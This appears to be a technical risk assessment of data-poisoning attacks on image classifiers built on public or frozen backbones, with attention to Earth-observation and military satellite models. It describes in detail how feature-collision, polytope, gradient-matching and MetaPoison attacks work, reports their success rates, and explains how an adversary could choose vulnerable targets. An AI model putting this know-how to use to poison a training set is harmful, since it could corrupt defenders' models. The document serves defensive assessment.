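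An example with two features shows why surrounding the target can work better than getting close to it. The target is at (0, 0), a clean class-A image is at (−5, 0), and clean class-B images are at (0.5, 3) and (0.5, −3). The attacker first places two poisons, labeled class A, at (−1, 0.5) and (−1, −0.5). They are the closest training images to the target, at a distance of about 1.1. But both are on the same side of it, and the widest-margin boundary is the vertical line at −0.25, which leaves the target in class B.

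Moving the poisons to (0, 2) and (0, −2) puts them almost twice as far from the target, but the target lies on the line between them. The boundary shifts to 0.25, and the target is classified as A. The honest images keep their correct labels in both cases.

The looser requirement also helps an attacker who doesn't know the defender's extractor. The attacker can sum the objective over several surrogate extractors and let the weights differ between them, so the target may occupy a different part of the shape in each. The attacker hopes the target will also be inside the shape, or nearly inside it, in the defender's feature space. Because no single poison has to match the target, the poisons also show fewer traces of it.

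Aghakhani and colleagues found a flaw in this method. The objective gains nothing from moving the target further in once it has crossed the edge, so the search tends to leave it close to the edge. A slight difference between the surrogate's feature space and the defender's can then put it outside, where the guarantee no longer applies. Their bullseye polytope attack gives every poison the same weight and minimises

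*‖f(x_t) − (1/k) Σ_j f(p_j)‖²*.

This is zero only when the target's features equal the average of the poisons' features, which leaves some room for error on every side. Fixing the weights also removes the slowest part of the older method's computation.

Aghakhani and colleagues adapted the objective to objects that the defender may photograph from an unknown angle. They replaced *f(x_t)* with the average features of several pictures of the same object. With cars as the targets and a frozen extractor, the poisons worked on about half of the views that the attacker had not used. A defender can therefore rely less on feature collision's sensitivity to the exact target image, although rotating a car in front of a camera is a much simpler change than a new season or a different satellite pass.

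Neither polytope method prevents retraining from changing the extractor. Aghakhani and colleagues acknowledge that full retraining shifts the region around the target unpredictably, even if the attacker started with the right backbone. The guarantee also holds only if the head gives every poison the same label the analyst did. In their tests with surrogates, the trained model sometimes assigned poisons to the target's true class, which weakened the attack.

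Much of this uncertainty disappears if the defender uses a frozen public backbone, because the attacker can compute the features directly and confirm that the target lies inside the polytope before releasing any poison. The attacker still can't be sure whether all the poisons will enter the training set, whether resizing or cropping will alter their features, or whether the head will fit every one of them. An attacker limited to arranging objects may not be able to produce the required features.

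Researchers still use both the original objective and its successors. *The Alignment Illusion* (2025) applies feature collision to the frozen image encoders in systems that train image generators from human preferences. Han and colleagues test their 2026 defence against seven attacks, including feature collision and bullseye polytope.

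## Estimate the risk from published success rates

Researchers measure attack success rates with the poisons already in the training set, so the rates don't account for the chance that the poisons never get there. The most useful published rates come from the benchmark by Schwarzschild and colleagues, who tested several attacks under the same conditions, with and without access to the defender's feature extractor.

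### The benchmark

In the CIFAR-10 tests, Schwarzschild and colleagues pre-trained extractors on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, and froze them. They then trained linear heads on 2,500 CIFAR-10 images, 25 of which were poisoned. The attacker could change each pixel value by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255. Every rate is an average over 100 trials with randomly drawn targets and classes.

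The attacker always crafted the poisons on a ResNet-18. The defender used the same network in the white-box tests, and a VGG11 or a MobileNetV2, which have different designs, in the black-box tests. The published black-box rate is the average for those two networks.

The TinyImageNet tests followed the same plan, with 250 poisons. The extractors trained on 100 of the dataset's 200 classes, and the heads on the other 100. The attacker used a VGG16, and the black-box victims were a ResNet-34 and a MobileNetV2. For comparison, Schwarzschild and colleagues also trained whole networks from scratch, with 500 poisons among the 50,000 images of CIFAR-10 or 250 in all of TinyImageNet.

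| Attack | CIFAR-10 white-box | CIFAR-10 black-box | CIFAR-10 from scratch | TinyImageNet white-box | TinyImageNet black-box | TinyImageNet from scratch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature collision | 22% | 7% | 1.3% | 49% | 2% or 32% (sources conflict) | 4% |
| Convex polytope | 33% | 7% | 0.7% | 14% | 1% | 0% |
| Bullseye polytope | 85% | 8.5% | 2.3% | 100% | 10.5% | 44% |
| Gradient matching | not tested | not tested | 26% | not tested | not tested | 32% |

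A defender with a frozen public backbone should plan around bullseye polytope's success rates of 85% and 100%, because an attacker can choose that method. Feature collision, the original 2018 technique, succeeded only 22% of the time, but an attacker doesn't have to use it. Two backdoor attacks in the same benchmark never exceeded 10%.

The CIFAR-10 figures are somewhat uncertain. An appendix to the paper lists lower white-box rates of 16% for feature collision and 24% for convex polytope, although another test in the same appendix repeats the 22% and 33%. The bullseye figures are the same throughout. Even without this discrepancy, a rate near 22% measured over 100 trials has a standard error of about four percentage points.

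The collision methods failed on CIFAR-10 when networks were trained from scratch, because the features that the poisons were meant to match did not exist until training produced them. Gradient matching, an attack designed for this case, creates poisons that move the network's weights in the direction that training on the mislabelled target would. Its success rate averaged 26%, but ranged from 45% on a ResNet-18 to 8% on a VGG11. Bullseye polytope's 44% on TinyImageNet is an exception to the collision methods' poor results, but it comes from only 25 trials and has a standard error of about ten percentage points.

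### What the gap between white-box and black-box measures

Access to the defender's extractor raised bullseye polytope's success rate by 76.5 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 89.5 on TinyImageNet. This gap is the best available measure, though only an approximate one, of how much a shared backbone helps an attacker, because the same poisons were tested on models whose extractor the attacker could access and on models whose extractor it could not.

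The black-box victims had different designs from the attacker's network but were pre-trained on the same data. A private backbone trained on undisclosed imagery might differ more from any surrogate, and keeping it private would then give more protection than it did in the benchmark. However, the benchmark's attacker used a single surrogate, and an attacker who uses several can do much better.

Schwarzschild and colleagues crafted feature-collision poisons against several networks at once. With 100 poisons instead of 25, the attack succeeded 40% of the time against the white-box victim and 33% against the black-box victims. Poisons crafted on one network had succeeded 59% and 5% of the time, so white-box success fell, but the gap shrank from 54 percentage points to 7. Convex polytope poisons had a similarly small gap, with success rates of 33% white-box and 28% black-box.

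The paper's description of this test does not list the networks in the group. If the group included the victims' designs, the result applies best to an attacker who can narrow the defender's backbone to a short list of public ones. An attacker facing a private backbone of unknown design would probably do worse.

If correct, the 32% in the table would be a second exception to the rule that attacks fail without the extractor. It comes from the online leaderboard that Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues publish with their code, but their paper gives 2% in both its main table and its appendix. The paper's error margin also fits 2%. The result has a margin of five points, which the appendix assigns to any test with fewer than five successes or failures. A rate of 32% over 100 trials would have a margin of 4.7 points.

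The lower figure is therefore more likely to be right, although the leaderboard could contain a later correction. If 32% were correct, feature collision would have kept about two-thirds of its white-box success on a network the attacker had never seen, and hiding the backbone would have given little protection against it on that dataset. A cautious assessor can base the same warning about hidden backbones on the multi-network test, where the published figures don't conflict.

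Some of the black-box attack successes on CIFAR-10 may be ordinary classification errors. Without poisons, heads on the two victim networks classified about 75% and 80% of test images correctly. If their mistakes were spread evenly over the nine wrong classes, a random target would receive the attacker's chosen label 2% to 3% of the time even without poisoning. The benchmark's description does not mention excluding targets that already received that label, so poisoning may account for only four or five points of a 7% success rate.

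Low success rates can still add up if an adversary has many sites and hiding any one of them would be enough. With ten independent attempts at 7% each, the chance of at least one success is about 52%. But attempts against the same head would not be fully independent, and each would need its own poisons. An attacker without the extractor also would not know which attempt had worked.

### How many poisons the rates assume

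The benchmark's 25 poisons were 1% of the training set, but Schwarzschild and colleagues specify that the base images come from a single class. Each class had 250 images, so the attacker controlled a tenth of that class. They consider this a large budget. When they searched Google Images for each CIFAR-10 class, the most common source supplied 5 to 14 of the first 100 results.

In military imagery, an adversary might influence much more than a tenth of a class. If a defender trains a model to recognise one country's vehicles, most of the examples may show that country's own bases, where its armed forces could influence the images by arranging vehicles rather than editing pixels.

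Feature collision succeeds much more often when the attacker poisons a larger share of the training data. Its white-box success rate was 22% with 25 poisons, 59% with 100, and 93% with 250, when the attacker controlled every image of the base class. Schwarzschild and colleagues describe the gains from larger budgets as almost always small, which is true of the backdoors they tested but not of feature collision. TinyImageNet has 500 training images per class, so the standard budget of 250 poisons equals half of one class. This may partly explain bullseye polytope's perfect score there.

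The percentage of training data that is poisoned is a poor guide to risk. When Schwarzschild and colleagues held it at 1% and changed the size of the training set, attack success rates showed no consistent trend. With 5 poisons among 500 images, feature collision worked in about 2% of trials and convex polytope in 19%. With 250 poisons among 25,000 images, feature collision worked in 14% and convex polytope in 2%. An organisation with a few hundred labelled images therefore cannot scale the benchmark figures to fit its own dataset. It should record how many images of each class came from places or sources that an adversary controls.

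### Conditions that lower the estimate

Before building the benchmark, Schwarzschild and colleagues recreated the original papers' conditions, then varied them to see how much each one affected the results. The recreated setup for feature collision used 50 poisons and a small AlexNet retrained in full, and the one for convex polytope used five poisons and a frozen ResNet-18.

| Condition | Feature collision | Convex polytope |
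|---|---|---|
| Original conditions, recreated | 92% | 88% |
| Ordinary modern pre-training | 51% | 12% |
| Changes capped at 8 out of 255 | 7% | 80% |
| Separate data for pre-training and fine-tuning | 16% | 100% |
| Victim network of a different design | 4% | 16% |
| Target image mirrored | 7% | 40% |

In "ordinary modern pre-training", the developer rescales the pixel values to a standard range, randomly crops and mirrors the training images, and uses stochastic gradient descent, a standard method for adjusting the weights. These common choices aren't security measures, but together they cut feature collision's success rate by almost half. For convex polytope under the same conditions, the paper's main text gives 19% rather than 12%.

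A defender should not subtract these reductions from the benchmark's rates, because the benchmark already includes modern pre-training, the cap on pixel changes and separate datasets. Bullseye polytope still reached 85% under those conditions. The developer of a public backbone has also usually made the pre-training choices before the defender downloads it, so the defender cannot add them as extra protection.

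The mirrored target is different because the benchmark assumes the attacker has the exact target image. A real attacker must craft the poisons before the defender trains the model, and the satellite may not take the target image until months later. Schwarzschild and colleagues used mirroring as a mild stand-in for this problem and concluded that such attacks are a weaker threat in physical settings than earlier work suggested.

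However, two aspects of the test may have made it unusually hard for feature collision to succeed. The recreated AlexNet was not trained on mirrored images, so little in its training would have made its features similar for an image and its mirror image. The poisons also contained a faint overlay of the original target, which did not match the mirrored one. A backbone trained on mirrored images would probably be less sensitive to mirroring. Shadows, snow, a different viewing angle or a different sensor could alter the features more than mirroring does.

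The 7% is therefore not a forecast of the success rate on the next satellite pass. Aghakhani and colleagues targeted several views of an object at once and succeeded on about half of the views they had held back, so the drop in success depends heavily on the method and on how much the image changes. For each important site, the assessor should ask how well an adversary could predict the defender's image. Images of a fixed radar station are fairly predictable when the same satellite photographs it at the same time of day, and the station's owner may be able to buy commercial pictures of it. Images of a mobile launcher in an unplanned location are much harder to predict.

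### Which targets are easy to poison

Success rates also vary widely between targets, which an average doesn't show. Xu and colleagues ran 900 gradient-matching attacks on networks trained from scratch, trying every possible wrong label for each of 100 aeroplane photographs. The average success rate was 79%, but 59% of the attacks worked in all eight repetitions and 17% worked less than 40% of the time.

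Xu and colleagues predict these differences with a score called ergodic prediction accuracy (EPA). A defender trains *M* clean models from different random starting weights, for *N* passes through the data each, and checks after every pass whether the model classifies the target correctly. The score is the share of correct answers,

*EPA = (1/MN) Σ_m Σ_n 1[f_{m,n}(x_t) = y_t]*,

where *f_{m,n}* is model *m* after pass *n*, *y_t* is the target's true class, and the bracket counts as 1 if the answer is correct and 0 otherwise. On CIFAR-10 they trained 100 models for 40 passes each. A low score suggests that the target lies near a class boundary.

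They then repeated the comparison on a frozen ResNet-18, with the same pre-training data and number of labelled images as the CIFAR-10 benchmark. This time they scored each target by the model's confidence in the true class instead of by counting correct answers. They included only targets that every clean model classified correctly at the end of training, so accidental errors could not count as successes. Feature collision worked on 28.4% of the low-scoring targets and 1.2% of the high-scoring ones. For bullseye polytope, the rates were 94.7% and 49.8%.

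Feature collision almost never succeeds against reliably classified targets, so the 22% average looks pessimistic for them. But bullseye polytope still succeeded about half the time against the hardest targets, so a good clean model does not protect a site from an attacker who has the extractor.

A high confidence score from the finished model cannot replace this test. In one comparison, Xu and colleagues selected two groups of aeroplane photographs that the clean model classified with more than 99% confidence on average. The attack succeeded 47% of the time in the group with the higher EPA and 91% of the time in the group with the lower EPA. The defender has to check the model's predictions throughout training, which is practical with a frozen backbone because only the head needs retraining.

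An attack's success also depends on which wrong label the attacker wants. For ship photographs, attacks succeeded 93% of the time on average with the easiest wrong label and 67% with the hardest. Xu and colleagues estimate this difficulty with a "poisoning distance". They move a clean model's weights in the direction that favours the attacker's label and measure the smallest single adjustment that makes the model give the target that label. Calculating the distance for all nine wrong labels took 1.3 seconds for one set of weights. For ships, the distance was shorter for the easiest label, as expected, but for horses it ranked the labels the wrong way round.

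Adding more poisons did not fully make up for a difficult target. In a small test of gradient matching, increasing the poisons from 1% to 5% of the training data raised success on the hardest targets only from 64% to 73%. Attacks on easy targets succeeded 70% of the time when poisons made up only 0.1% of the data.

EPA failed on TinyImageNet. In both gradient-matching tests there, the targets it rated easy to poison were harder to poison than the ones it rated hard. Xu and colleagues suspect that 500 images per class were too few for the networks, which were trained from scratch, to learn stable predictions. EPA did work for heads trained on a frozen extractor with only 250 images per class. Even so, its ranking is only a rough guide for a defender with many similar vehicle classes and few examples of each.

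An adversary with the same public backbone and similar images could calculate the same scores and choose the weakest sites. Xu and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that attackers could always find easy targets by running trial attacks, so the new scores mainly save attackers computing time.

### Poisoning to lower overall accuracy

Targeted success rates do not cover indiscriminate poisoning. *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Feature Extractors* examines this kind of attack on heads trained on a trusted, frozen extractor. The attacker knows both the extractor and the training data. They first find head weights that perform poorly, then calculate which additional features would lead training to those weights, and finally search for normal-looking images with those features. The last step adapts feature collision to match the calculated features instead of a target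 image's features.

The main test used a ResNet-50, pre-trained on ImageNet without labels, with a head for CIFAR-10. In the milder of the two settings, adding 1,500 poisons, equal to 3% of the clean training set, reduced accuracy from 93.0% to 71.5%. Of these poisons, 181 had pixel values far outside the normal range, and removing them shrank the drop in accuracy from 21.5 points to 7.2. The harsher setting allowed larger changes to the images, and accuracy fell to about 60%. It produced 274 such outliers, and removing them shrank the drop to 6.7 points.

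An ordinary 8-bit image file could not store such extreme values, but many satellite products use 16 bits per pixel and could store them. A simple range check would therefore be worthwhile, but it would not remove the other poisons, which still lower the model's performance by about seven points.

The last step, turning the calculated features into images, limited the attack. Accuracy fell by 43 points when the researchers inserted the features directly into the training data, but they could not find normal-looking images that fully reproduced those features. Even an attacker who knows the extractor completely can still struggle to make plausible images that produce the intended features.

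Results on a medical dataset are less comforting. With the same backbone and a head trained on 5,000 microscope images of tissue, the poisons that remained after removal lowered accuracy by 15.3 points, from 79.1% to 63.8%. The paper suggests that heads are more vulnerable when the new images look very different from those used in pre-training. If so, using a backbone trained on web photographs for radar images would be a concern, but one medical dataset is little evidence for a general rule.

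Freezing the backbone helped against one other attack, in which the adversary subtly changes every training image. Accuracy fell by 7.9 points with the backbone frozen and by 29 points when the researchers retrained the whole pre-trained network. The choice between freezing and retraining therefore depends partly on which attack the defender expects.

### Larger and newer models

All the targeted rates above come from small networks that classified small photographs. Many current backbones are vision transformers, a newer type of network that splits an image into patches and relates them to one another, and many are trained on very large collections of unlabelled images. Comparable white-box and black-box rates for feature collision or bullseye polytope on these models are hard to find, even in work from 2025 and 2026.

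The closest evidence is another test in *Indiscriminate Data Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Feature Extractors*, which used a vision transformer pre-trained without labels. The clean model reached 98.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10, and poisoning lowered this by 6.3 points after anomalous images were removed. The drop was about the same as with the ResNet-50, so the newer design offered no obvious protection. The test did not measure whether an attacker could make the model mislabel one chosen image.

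*Backdooring CLIP through Concept Confusion* (2025) reports much higher success with a backdoor attack on CLIP, a family of models trained on images and their captions. The attack links the attacker's label to a visual concept, such as an engine or a headlight. On CIFAR-10 it worked nearly every time, even when only 0.1% of the training data was poisoned, and accuracy on clean images stayed above 96%. Four vision transformers of different sizes were all vulnerable. This is strong evidence that large models can be poisoned with few examples. However, a backdoor depends on a trigger in the image, so its success rate can't be used to estimate how often feature collision would succeed.

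Some self-supervised models also seem to resist small image changes better. *Backbone is All You Need* (2026) tested evasion attacks on detectors of AI-generated images built on frozen backbones. The attack success rate against DINOv2, a vision transformer trained without labels, never exceeded 62%, which the paper attributes to the stability of the model's features. Feature collision also relies on small image changes that move the features a long way, so the same stability might make collisions harder to produce. But 62% is still a high rate, and evasion results are only an indirect guide to poisoning.

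Better backbones could also reduce the average risk because they should leave fewer targets near a class boundary, where Xu and colleagues found poisoning easiest. Many of the benchmark's targets probably lay near one, since its clean heads were right only 75% to 80% of the time. However, larger input images give an attacker more pixels to adjust, and a longer list of features makes it easier for the head to fit a poison along with everything else. Without direct tests, it is unclear which effect is stronger.

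## Check whether those rates apply to Earth-observation models

Nobody appears to have published a test of feature-collision poisons on an Earth-observation foundation model. Searches of preprint archives and the web found none, but they could have missed a paper in a specialist journal, and a defence laboratory might have run such a test without publishing it. The benchmark rates come from tests on small networks and everyday photographs. Without a direct test, there is only indirect evidence on whether those rates apply to Earth-observation models.

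### An attack computed on public networks

The most relevant experiment tests an evasion attack. In *On the Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Transfer Learning in Remote Sensing*, Bai, Tian and colleagues (2025) asked how much damage an attacker could do to a remote-sensing classifier if they knew only which public network it was built from. They took four networks pre-trained on ImageNet photographs, froze most of each one, and trained new final layers on two collections of aerial images, UCM (21 classes, such as harbours and storage tanks) and AID (30 classes).

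Bai and colleagues computed the attack patterns from the public network and 5,000 ImageNet photographs, without using the finished classifiers or any aerial images. Each pattern pushes a small group of the network's features to abnormally high values when added to a picture. The researchers added ten such patterns in turn to every test image. They changed no pixel value by more than 16 on a scale from 0 to 255, a limit twice that of the poisoning benchmark.

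When the pattern and the classifier came from the same public network, accuracy fell by an average of 76 percentage points on UCM and 80 on AID, from clean levels of about 90%. The paper's headline figures of 48% and 60% are average drops in percentage points for a harder case, in which the classifier came from a different network. These figures look too high, because the individual results in the same table average only about 39 points on UCM and 54 on AID.

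These results support one premise of the poisoning argument, that an attacker with the public backbone can see what the defender's head receives. Bai and colleagues show that a change computed on the public copy affects classifiers trained for unrelated tasks, even though the attacker knows neither their labels nor their heads. This is unsurprising when most layers are frozen, but it confirms that an attacker can do real damage with only the public file.

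A collision poison is harder to pull off than the evasion attack because it has to match one particular target and then shift the decision boundary during training. The evasion attack succeeds if the classifier gives any wrong answer, so it only has to disrupt a few features. A network could therefore be very vulnerable to these patterns and still resist poisoning.

Changing the network also affects the two attacks differently. The patterns kept at least half their effect on classifiers built from a different network, while bullseye polytope's success rate on CIFAR-10 fell from 85% to 8.5%. An assessor who relied on the evasion results would probably underestimate how much a hidden backbone protects against poisoning.

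Some of the lost accuracy may also have little to do with the attack's aim. The results tables don't compare the attack with random noise of the same strength, which might also have caused errors. In a preliminary trial, accuracy was 86% with a pattern designed only to bring one feature to its normal average. This suggests that the deliberate push caused most of the damage, but the milder pattern may also have changed the pixels less.

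### How image quality affects the models

Ordinary image damage causes many errors in Earth-observation foundation models. *REOBench* (Li, Tao and colleagues, 2025) degraded high-resolution optical images in twelve ways, including haze, cloud, blur, sensor noise and rotation, at five levels of severity. It compared masked-image models with contrastive models trained to match images with captions. The table gives the range of average performance losses for each type of model.

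| Task and measure | Masked-image models | Contrastive models |
|---|---|---|
| Naming a whole scene (accuracy) | 12–29 points | 5–8 points |
| Classifying every pixel (overlap with the correct areas) | 9–10 points | 5–8 points |
| Finding objects (average precision) | 5–8 points | 5–6 points |

Results under individual conditions could be much worse than these averages. Motion blur reduced the scene accuracy of SatMAE++, a masked-image model, from 91% to 29%. The accuracy of the largest version of GeoRSCLIP, a contrastive model, fell from 97% to 71%. Li and colleagues suggest that training a model to reconstruct pixels makes it sensitive to local damage, while training it to match images with captions makes it rely on the broader content of a scene.

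Unstable features could help an attacker who edits files. If a modest change in the pixels moves the features a long way, the attacker can reach the target's features with a smaller edit, which an analyst is less likely to notice. But the benchmark measures errors under random damage, not how far the features move under a deliberate change, so a model that copes well with haze could still be vulnerable to a calculated edit.

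Instability also makes the poison harder to aim, because the target's features may change with the weather. In the earlier one-feature example, the poison moved the threshold to 3.8. If haze moved the launcher site's value from 3.6 to 3.9, the model would classify the site correctly despite the poison.

An edited file has the same features every time the defender loads it, unless the defender processes it first. Processing could matter, because compression artefacts alone cut SatMAE++'s scene accuracy by 29 points. A staged scene reaches the training set through the atmosphere and a sensor, so the attacker can't exactly predict the features of either the poison or the target. Unstable features therefore probably raise the risk from edited files when the target image is predictable, and lower the risk from staged scenes.

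### Poisoning studies on satellite and military images

Researchers have poisoned remote-sensing models, but mostly with backdoors. The 2022 review by Xu and colleagues describes the first such attack on satellite image classifiers, in which Brewer and colleagues pasted a white square into some of the training images as the trigger and gave those images false labels.

The white square was easy to see, but Dräger, Xu and Ghamisi (2022), in *Backdoor Attacks for Remote Sensing Data with Wavelet Transform*, hid the trigger by blending only the coarse structure of a second image into each poisoned image. The attack worked on four datasets, for classifying both whole scenes and individual pixels. Like the white-square attack, theirs changed the labels, moving each poisoned example to the next class on the list. A defender whose analysts label every image honestly would remove the false labels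 both attacks depend on.

In *CMo-IABA*, Zeng, Wei and colleagues (2026) attacked six types of radar image classifier, using an automatic search to find triggers that are hard to see. The test data included MSTAR, a US Air Force collection for target recognition. They report that their attack outperformed five earlier ones. It is another backdoor that needs a trigger, whatever it assumes about labels.

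*AutoDetect* (Liezenga, Wijnja and colleagues, 2025), from the Dutch research organisation TNO, is the study closest to a military application, and it found poisoning fairly difficult. The researchers collected a small set of vehicle images and attacked object detectors with a modified version of BadDet, which adds visible patches and changes labels. The attack worked only when they poisoned a substantial portion of the data, and they question whether it would be practical. This is useful evidence about patch attacks, but a collision poison uses a different mechanism and may need fewer examples.

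Liezenga and colleagues also consider it unrealistic for an attacker to insert imperceptible noise into military images, because strict security protects the data and the cameras. They find a printed patch on a tank more plausible. Their argument is convincing for images from the defender's own sensors, but less so for open datasets, which they say are increasingly common in military development and usually too large to inspect in full.

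These experiments show that remote-sensing and military models can learn what an attacker wants from poisoned data. None of them tested an attack with correct labels and no trigger, so they don't give a success rate for feature collision.

### What differs from the benchmark models

The networks in the poisoning benchmark learned from labelled photographs, so their features already separated many classes of object. Masked-image pre-training uses no class labels. In tests by Li and colleagues, two masked-image models with a linear head, SatMAE and Scale-MAE, classified only 72% and 76% of clean scenes correctly, while the contrastive models with trained heads reached 95% to 97%. A head that separates the classes poorly probably leaves more targets near a boundary, where they are easier to poison. Masked pre-training may therefore raise the risk for a defender who freezes the backbone. But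 a defender may also respond to the low accuracy by retraining the backbone, which would make collisions harder.

Satellite images often have many more spectral bands than the three in a colour photograph. The extra bands give someone who edits files more values to change, and an analyst who labels images on an ordinary colour display would not see a change confined to the infrared. Xu and colleagues consider evasion a more serious threat to hyperspectral models, whose images have many narrow bands, partly because training images are scarce. In one example from their review, a small disturbance reduced a classifier's overall accuracy to 35%. Extra bands therefore probably raise the risk from edited files, but they should lower the risk from staged scenes, because a decoy that looks right in visible light may be made of a material that looks wrong in the infrared.

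Radar images have few bands, but keeping a model private may protect it less if it uses radar rather than optical images. Xu and colleagues cite experiments in which evasion images crafted on one radar model fooled other models more often than optical evasion images did. If poisoned images transferred the same way, an attacker with a surrogate model would succeed more often against a private radar backbone than the benchmark's black-box rates suggest.

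Some models take as input a series of images of the same place. *Towards Scalable and Generalizable Earth Observation Data Mining via Foundation Model Composition* (2025) reports that Prithvi-EO-2.0 was trained on 4.2 million such series. An adversary who stages a scene would have to keep it in place for several satellite passes and predict several future images of the target.

Versions of Prithvi that use the date and location add another obstacle. The poison and the target usually come from different places, so their features may differ even if their pixels match well. Image series therefore probably lower the risk from staging, but they may raise the risk if attackers can contribute a complete edited series to an open dataset, because each extra image gives them more pixels to alter.

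Many military tasks require a model to find a vehicle in a large scene or outline an area, rather than classify the whole image. For these tasks, Li and colleagues attached larger heads that combine features from four depths of the backbone. A poisoned image would probably have to resemble the target at several depths, whereas the benchmark's linear head uses only the final features. The mathematical guarantee for polytope attacks also applies only to linear heads. Both differences should make collisions less reliable.

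Work on backdoors gives some support for this view for models that classify every pixel. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (2025), a survey, explains that the class a model assigns to one pixel also depends on the surrounding pixels. An early attack on the pixels of particular objects had a low success rate. The same dependence on context would affect a collision poison, and every training image also supplies many honestly labelled pixels.

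An object detector has to locate an object before classifying it, and Liezenga and colleagues doubt that attacks on classifiers transfer directly to detectors. But a detector can also fail in more ways, such as not reporting the vehicle. *Attacking by Aligning* (2023) describes clean-label backdoors for detectors, which leave every annotation unchanged and can make objects disappear or false ones appear. These attacks need a trigger, but they show that a detector can be poisoned even when its annotations are unaltered. The success rate of a collision attack is probably lower on a detector than in the benchmark, by an unknown amount.

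### Staged scenes

An assessor should treat success rates for edited files as upper bounds for the same number of staged poisons, because someone who stages a scene controls the objects in it but not the individual pixels. A file editor could reproduce any image that a staged scene produces, and could also make changes that no arrangement of vehicles would create. The bound is not strict, because the benchmark limits how much each pixel may change and moving a real vehicle can exceed that limit. There is little direct evidence to use instead, since even physical evasion remains poorly tested from the air. *SAIPAS* (2025) simulates radar reflectors placed on and around a target and reports that the literature contains no validated end-to-end test in flight. Xu and colleagues' review lists physical backdoors for Earth observation as an open question.

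### An experiment that would settle the question

The missing experiment would repeat the poisoning benchmark on Earth-observation models and fairly test whether keeping training images secret helps. A defending team would use two backbones of the same design, one public and one trained on images that the attacking team never sees. Training the second would be the main expense. According to *Towards Scalable and Generalizable Earth Observation Data Mining via Foundation Model Composition*, the 300-million-parameter version of Prithvi took about 21,000 GPU-hours to train, so a smaller pair would be sensible.

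The attackers would make poisons with the public backbone, and the defenders would train heads on both frozen backbones. Analysts would label every poison without knowing which images were poisoned, and could reject any image that looked wrong. The trials should include only targets that clean heads classify correctly. About 200 trials for each backbone would usually be enough to distinguish a success rate of 20% from one of 10%.

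Each target would need two images, one that the attackers had and another from a later satellite pass. The drop in attack success between the first and the second would show how much protection comes from ordinary changes in weather and viewing angle. The teams should also repeat the trials with a masked-image backbone and a contrastive one, and with heads that classify pixels or detect objects, because these differences could affect the results as much as secrecy does.

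The teams could study staging without arranging any scenes by replacing the edited files with genuine satellite images. They would search an archive for correctly labelled images of one class whose features already lie close to a target from another, add them to the training set, and retrain the head. This would show whether images that a sensor can record can cause the error. A skilled adversary might still stage scenes that work better than the images found in the archive.

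If poisoning succeeded often on the public backbone but rarely on the private one, that would confirm that sharing the model creates most of the risk. If it succeeded often on both, keeping the backbone private would achieve little. If it worked with edited files but almost never with genuine images, a defender could concentrate on files from outside sources and worry less about what an adversary places in view of a satellite.

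## Choose how much of the backbone to retrain

Most of the success rates so far come from attacks on frozen backbones, but a defender can retrain a public backbone after downloading it. The attacker computes a collision on the published weights, so the collision fails if retraining changes the features enough.

### How adaptation can break a collision

Let *f_0* be the published feature extractor and *f_1* the same extractor after the defender has adapted it. Adaptation changes the features of image *x* by *δ(x) = f_1(x) − f_0(x)*. For a poison *p* and a target *x_t*,

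*f_1(p) − f_1(x_t) = [f_0(p) − f_0(x_t)] + [δ(p) − δ(x_t)]*.

The first bracket is the gap between the two images' published features, which the attacker has made small. The second is the difference in how adaptation has moved those features. If adaptation shifts both images' features by the same amount, the collision remains, however far the features move.

With a frozen backbone, *δ* is zero for every image, so a collision lasts until the defender switches to another backbone or version. Full fine-tuning can change every weight, and training on the poison's label tends to separate the two images' features. In the earlier one-feature example, this moved the poison from 3.6 to 3.0 and the attack narrowly failed. But a short fine-tune with small weight updates on a few hundred images may barely move the features. Training an adapter also tends to separate the images, but it has fewer weights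 to adjust.

### Collision attacks on fully retrained networks

The main experiments on full retraining since 2018 date from 2020–2021. They used small networks and photographs only 32 pixels wide.

Aghakhani and colleagues pre-trained networks on 4,800 images from each of CIFAR-10's ten classes, then retrained every layer on 500 other images from the same classes. Five of the 500 were poisons, made from pictures of ships and meant to get one picture of a frog classified as a ship. The researchers ran this attack for 50 frog pictures on eight network designs. The attacker did not have the eight networks' weights and made the poisons using twelve surrogate networks, which covered four of the eight designs and were trained on the same pre-training images.

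The usual convex polytope attack matches only the final features. It succeeded less than 5% of the time against the retrained networks, compared with about 37% in a similar test on frozen ones. Retraining therefore stopped most attacks by an adversary who hadn't planned for it.

An adversary who expects retraining can match the target at several network layers at once. The convex polytope attack had a version that does this, and Aghakhani and colleagues did the same with bullseye polytope. The best version of bullseye polytope then beat convex polytope by an average of 26.75 percentage points, so it must have succeeded at least 26.75% of the time on average. The retrained networks kept nearly all of their normal accuracy. None of the attacks carried over to GoogLeNet, and Aghakhani and colleagues attribute this to its design being very different from the surrogates'.

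In another test, which targeted cars from a separate collection, bullseye polytope succeeded 51% of the time against fully retrained networks and convex polytope 34%. Against frozen extractors, bullseye poisons made from a single picture of a car worked on only about a third of the other views of it. The attack on the retrained networks was a different, multi-layer version, so the figures don't show that retraining helps an attacker, and they don't suggest that it protected these networks either.

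These rates may be too low for a public backbone, because an attacker would have the exact weights the defender starts from. They may also be too high, because the networks had already learned the ten classes, so retraining probably changed their features little. The features of a satellite backbone learning to recognise a new launcher might change more.

*MetaPoison* (Huang, Geiping and colleagues, 2020) creates poisons by simulating a short part of the defender's training instead of matching features. The method adjusts the poisons so that this training pushes the target towards the attacker's label. It repeats this for many copies of the network at different stages of training, so that the poisons work at whatever stage the defender's software uses them.

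The MetaPoison paper compared its attack with feature collision by recreating, as closely as possible, the 2018 retraining experiment by Shafahi and colleagues. The attacker again knew the pre-trained weights, and there were 30 random targets for each of two pairs of classes. MetaPoison succeeded every time with about 25 poisons among 50,000 images. Feature collision had succeeded about 60% of the time with 50 poisons, and only when a faint copy of the target was laid over each one. MetaPoison didn't need this overlay.

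One attack with five poisons succeeded even though the poisons' features did not match the target's. Retraining had moved the target across the decision boundary in some other way, so a defender who took the mismatch as a sign of safety would have been wrong.

MetaPoison doesn't need a pre-trained backbone either. When Huang and colleagues trained networks from scratch with 1% of the data poisoned, MetaPoison succeeded 40–90% of the time, depending on the network and classes, while feature collision never did. With 0.5% of the data poisoned, MetaPoison also worked in more than 15% of trials on Google's Cloud AutoML, a commercial service whose users can't see how it trains models.

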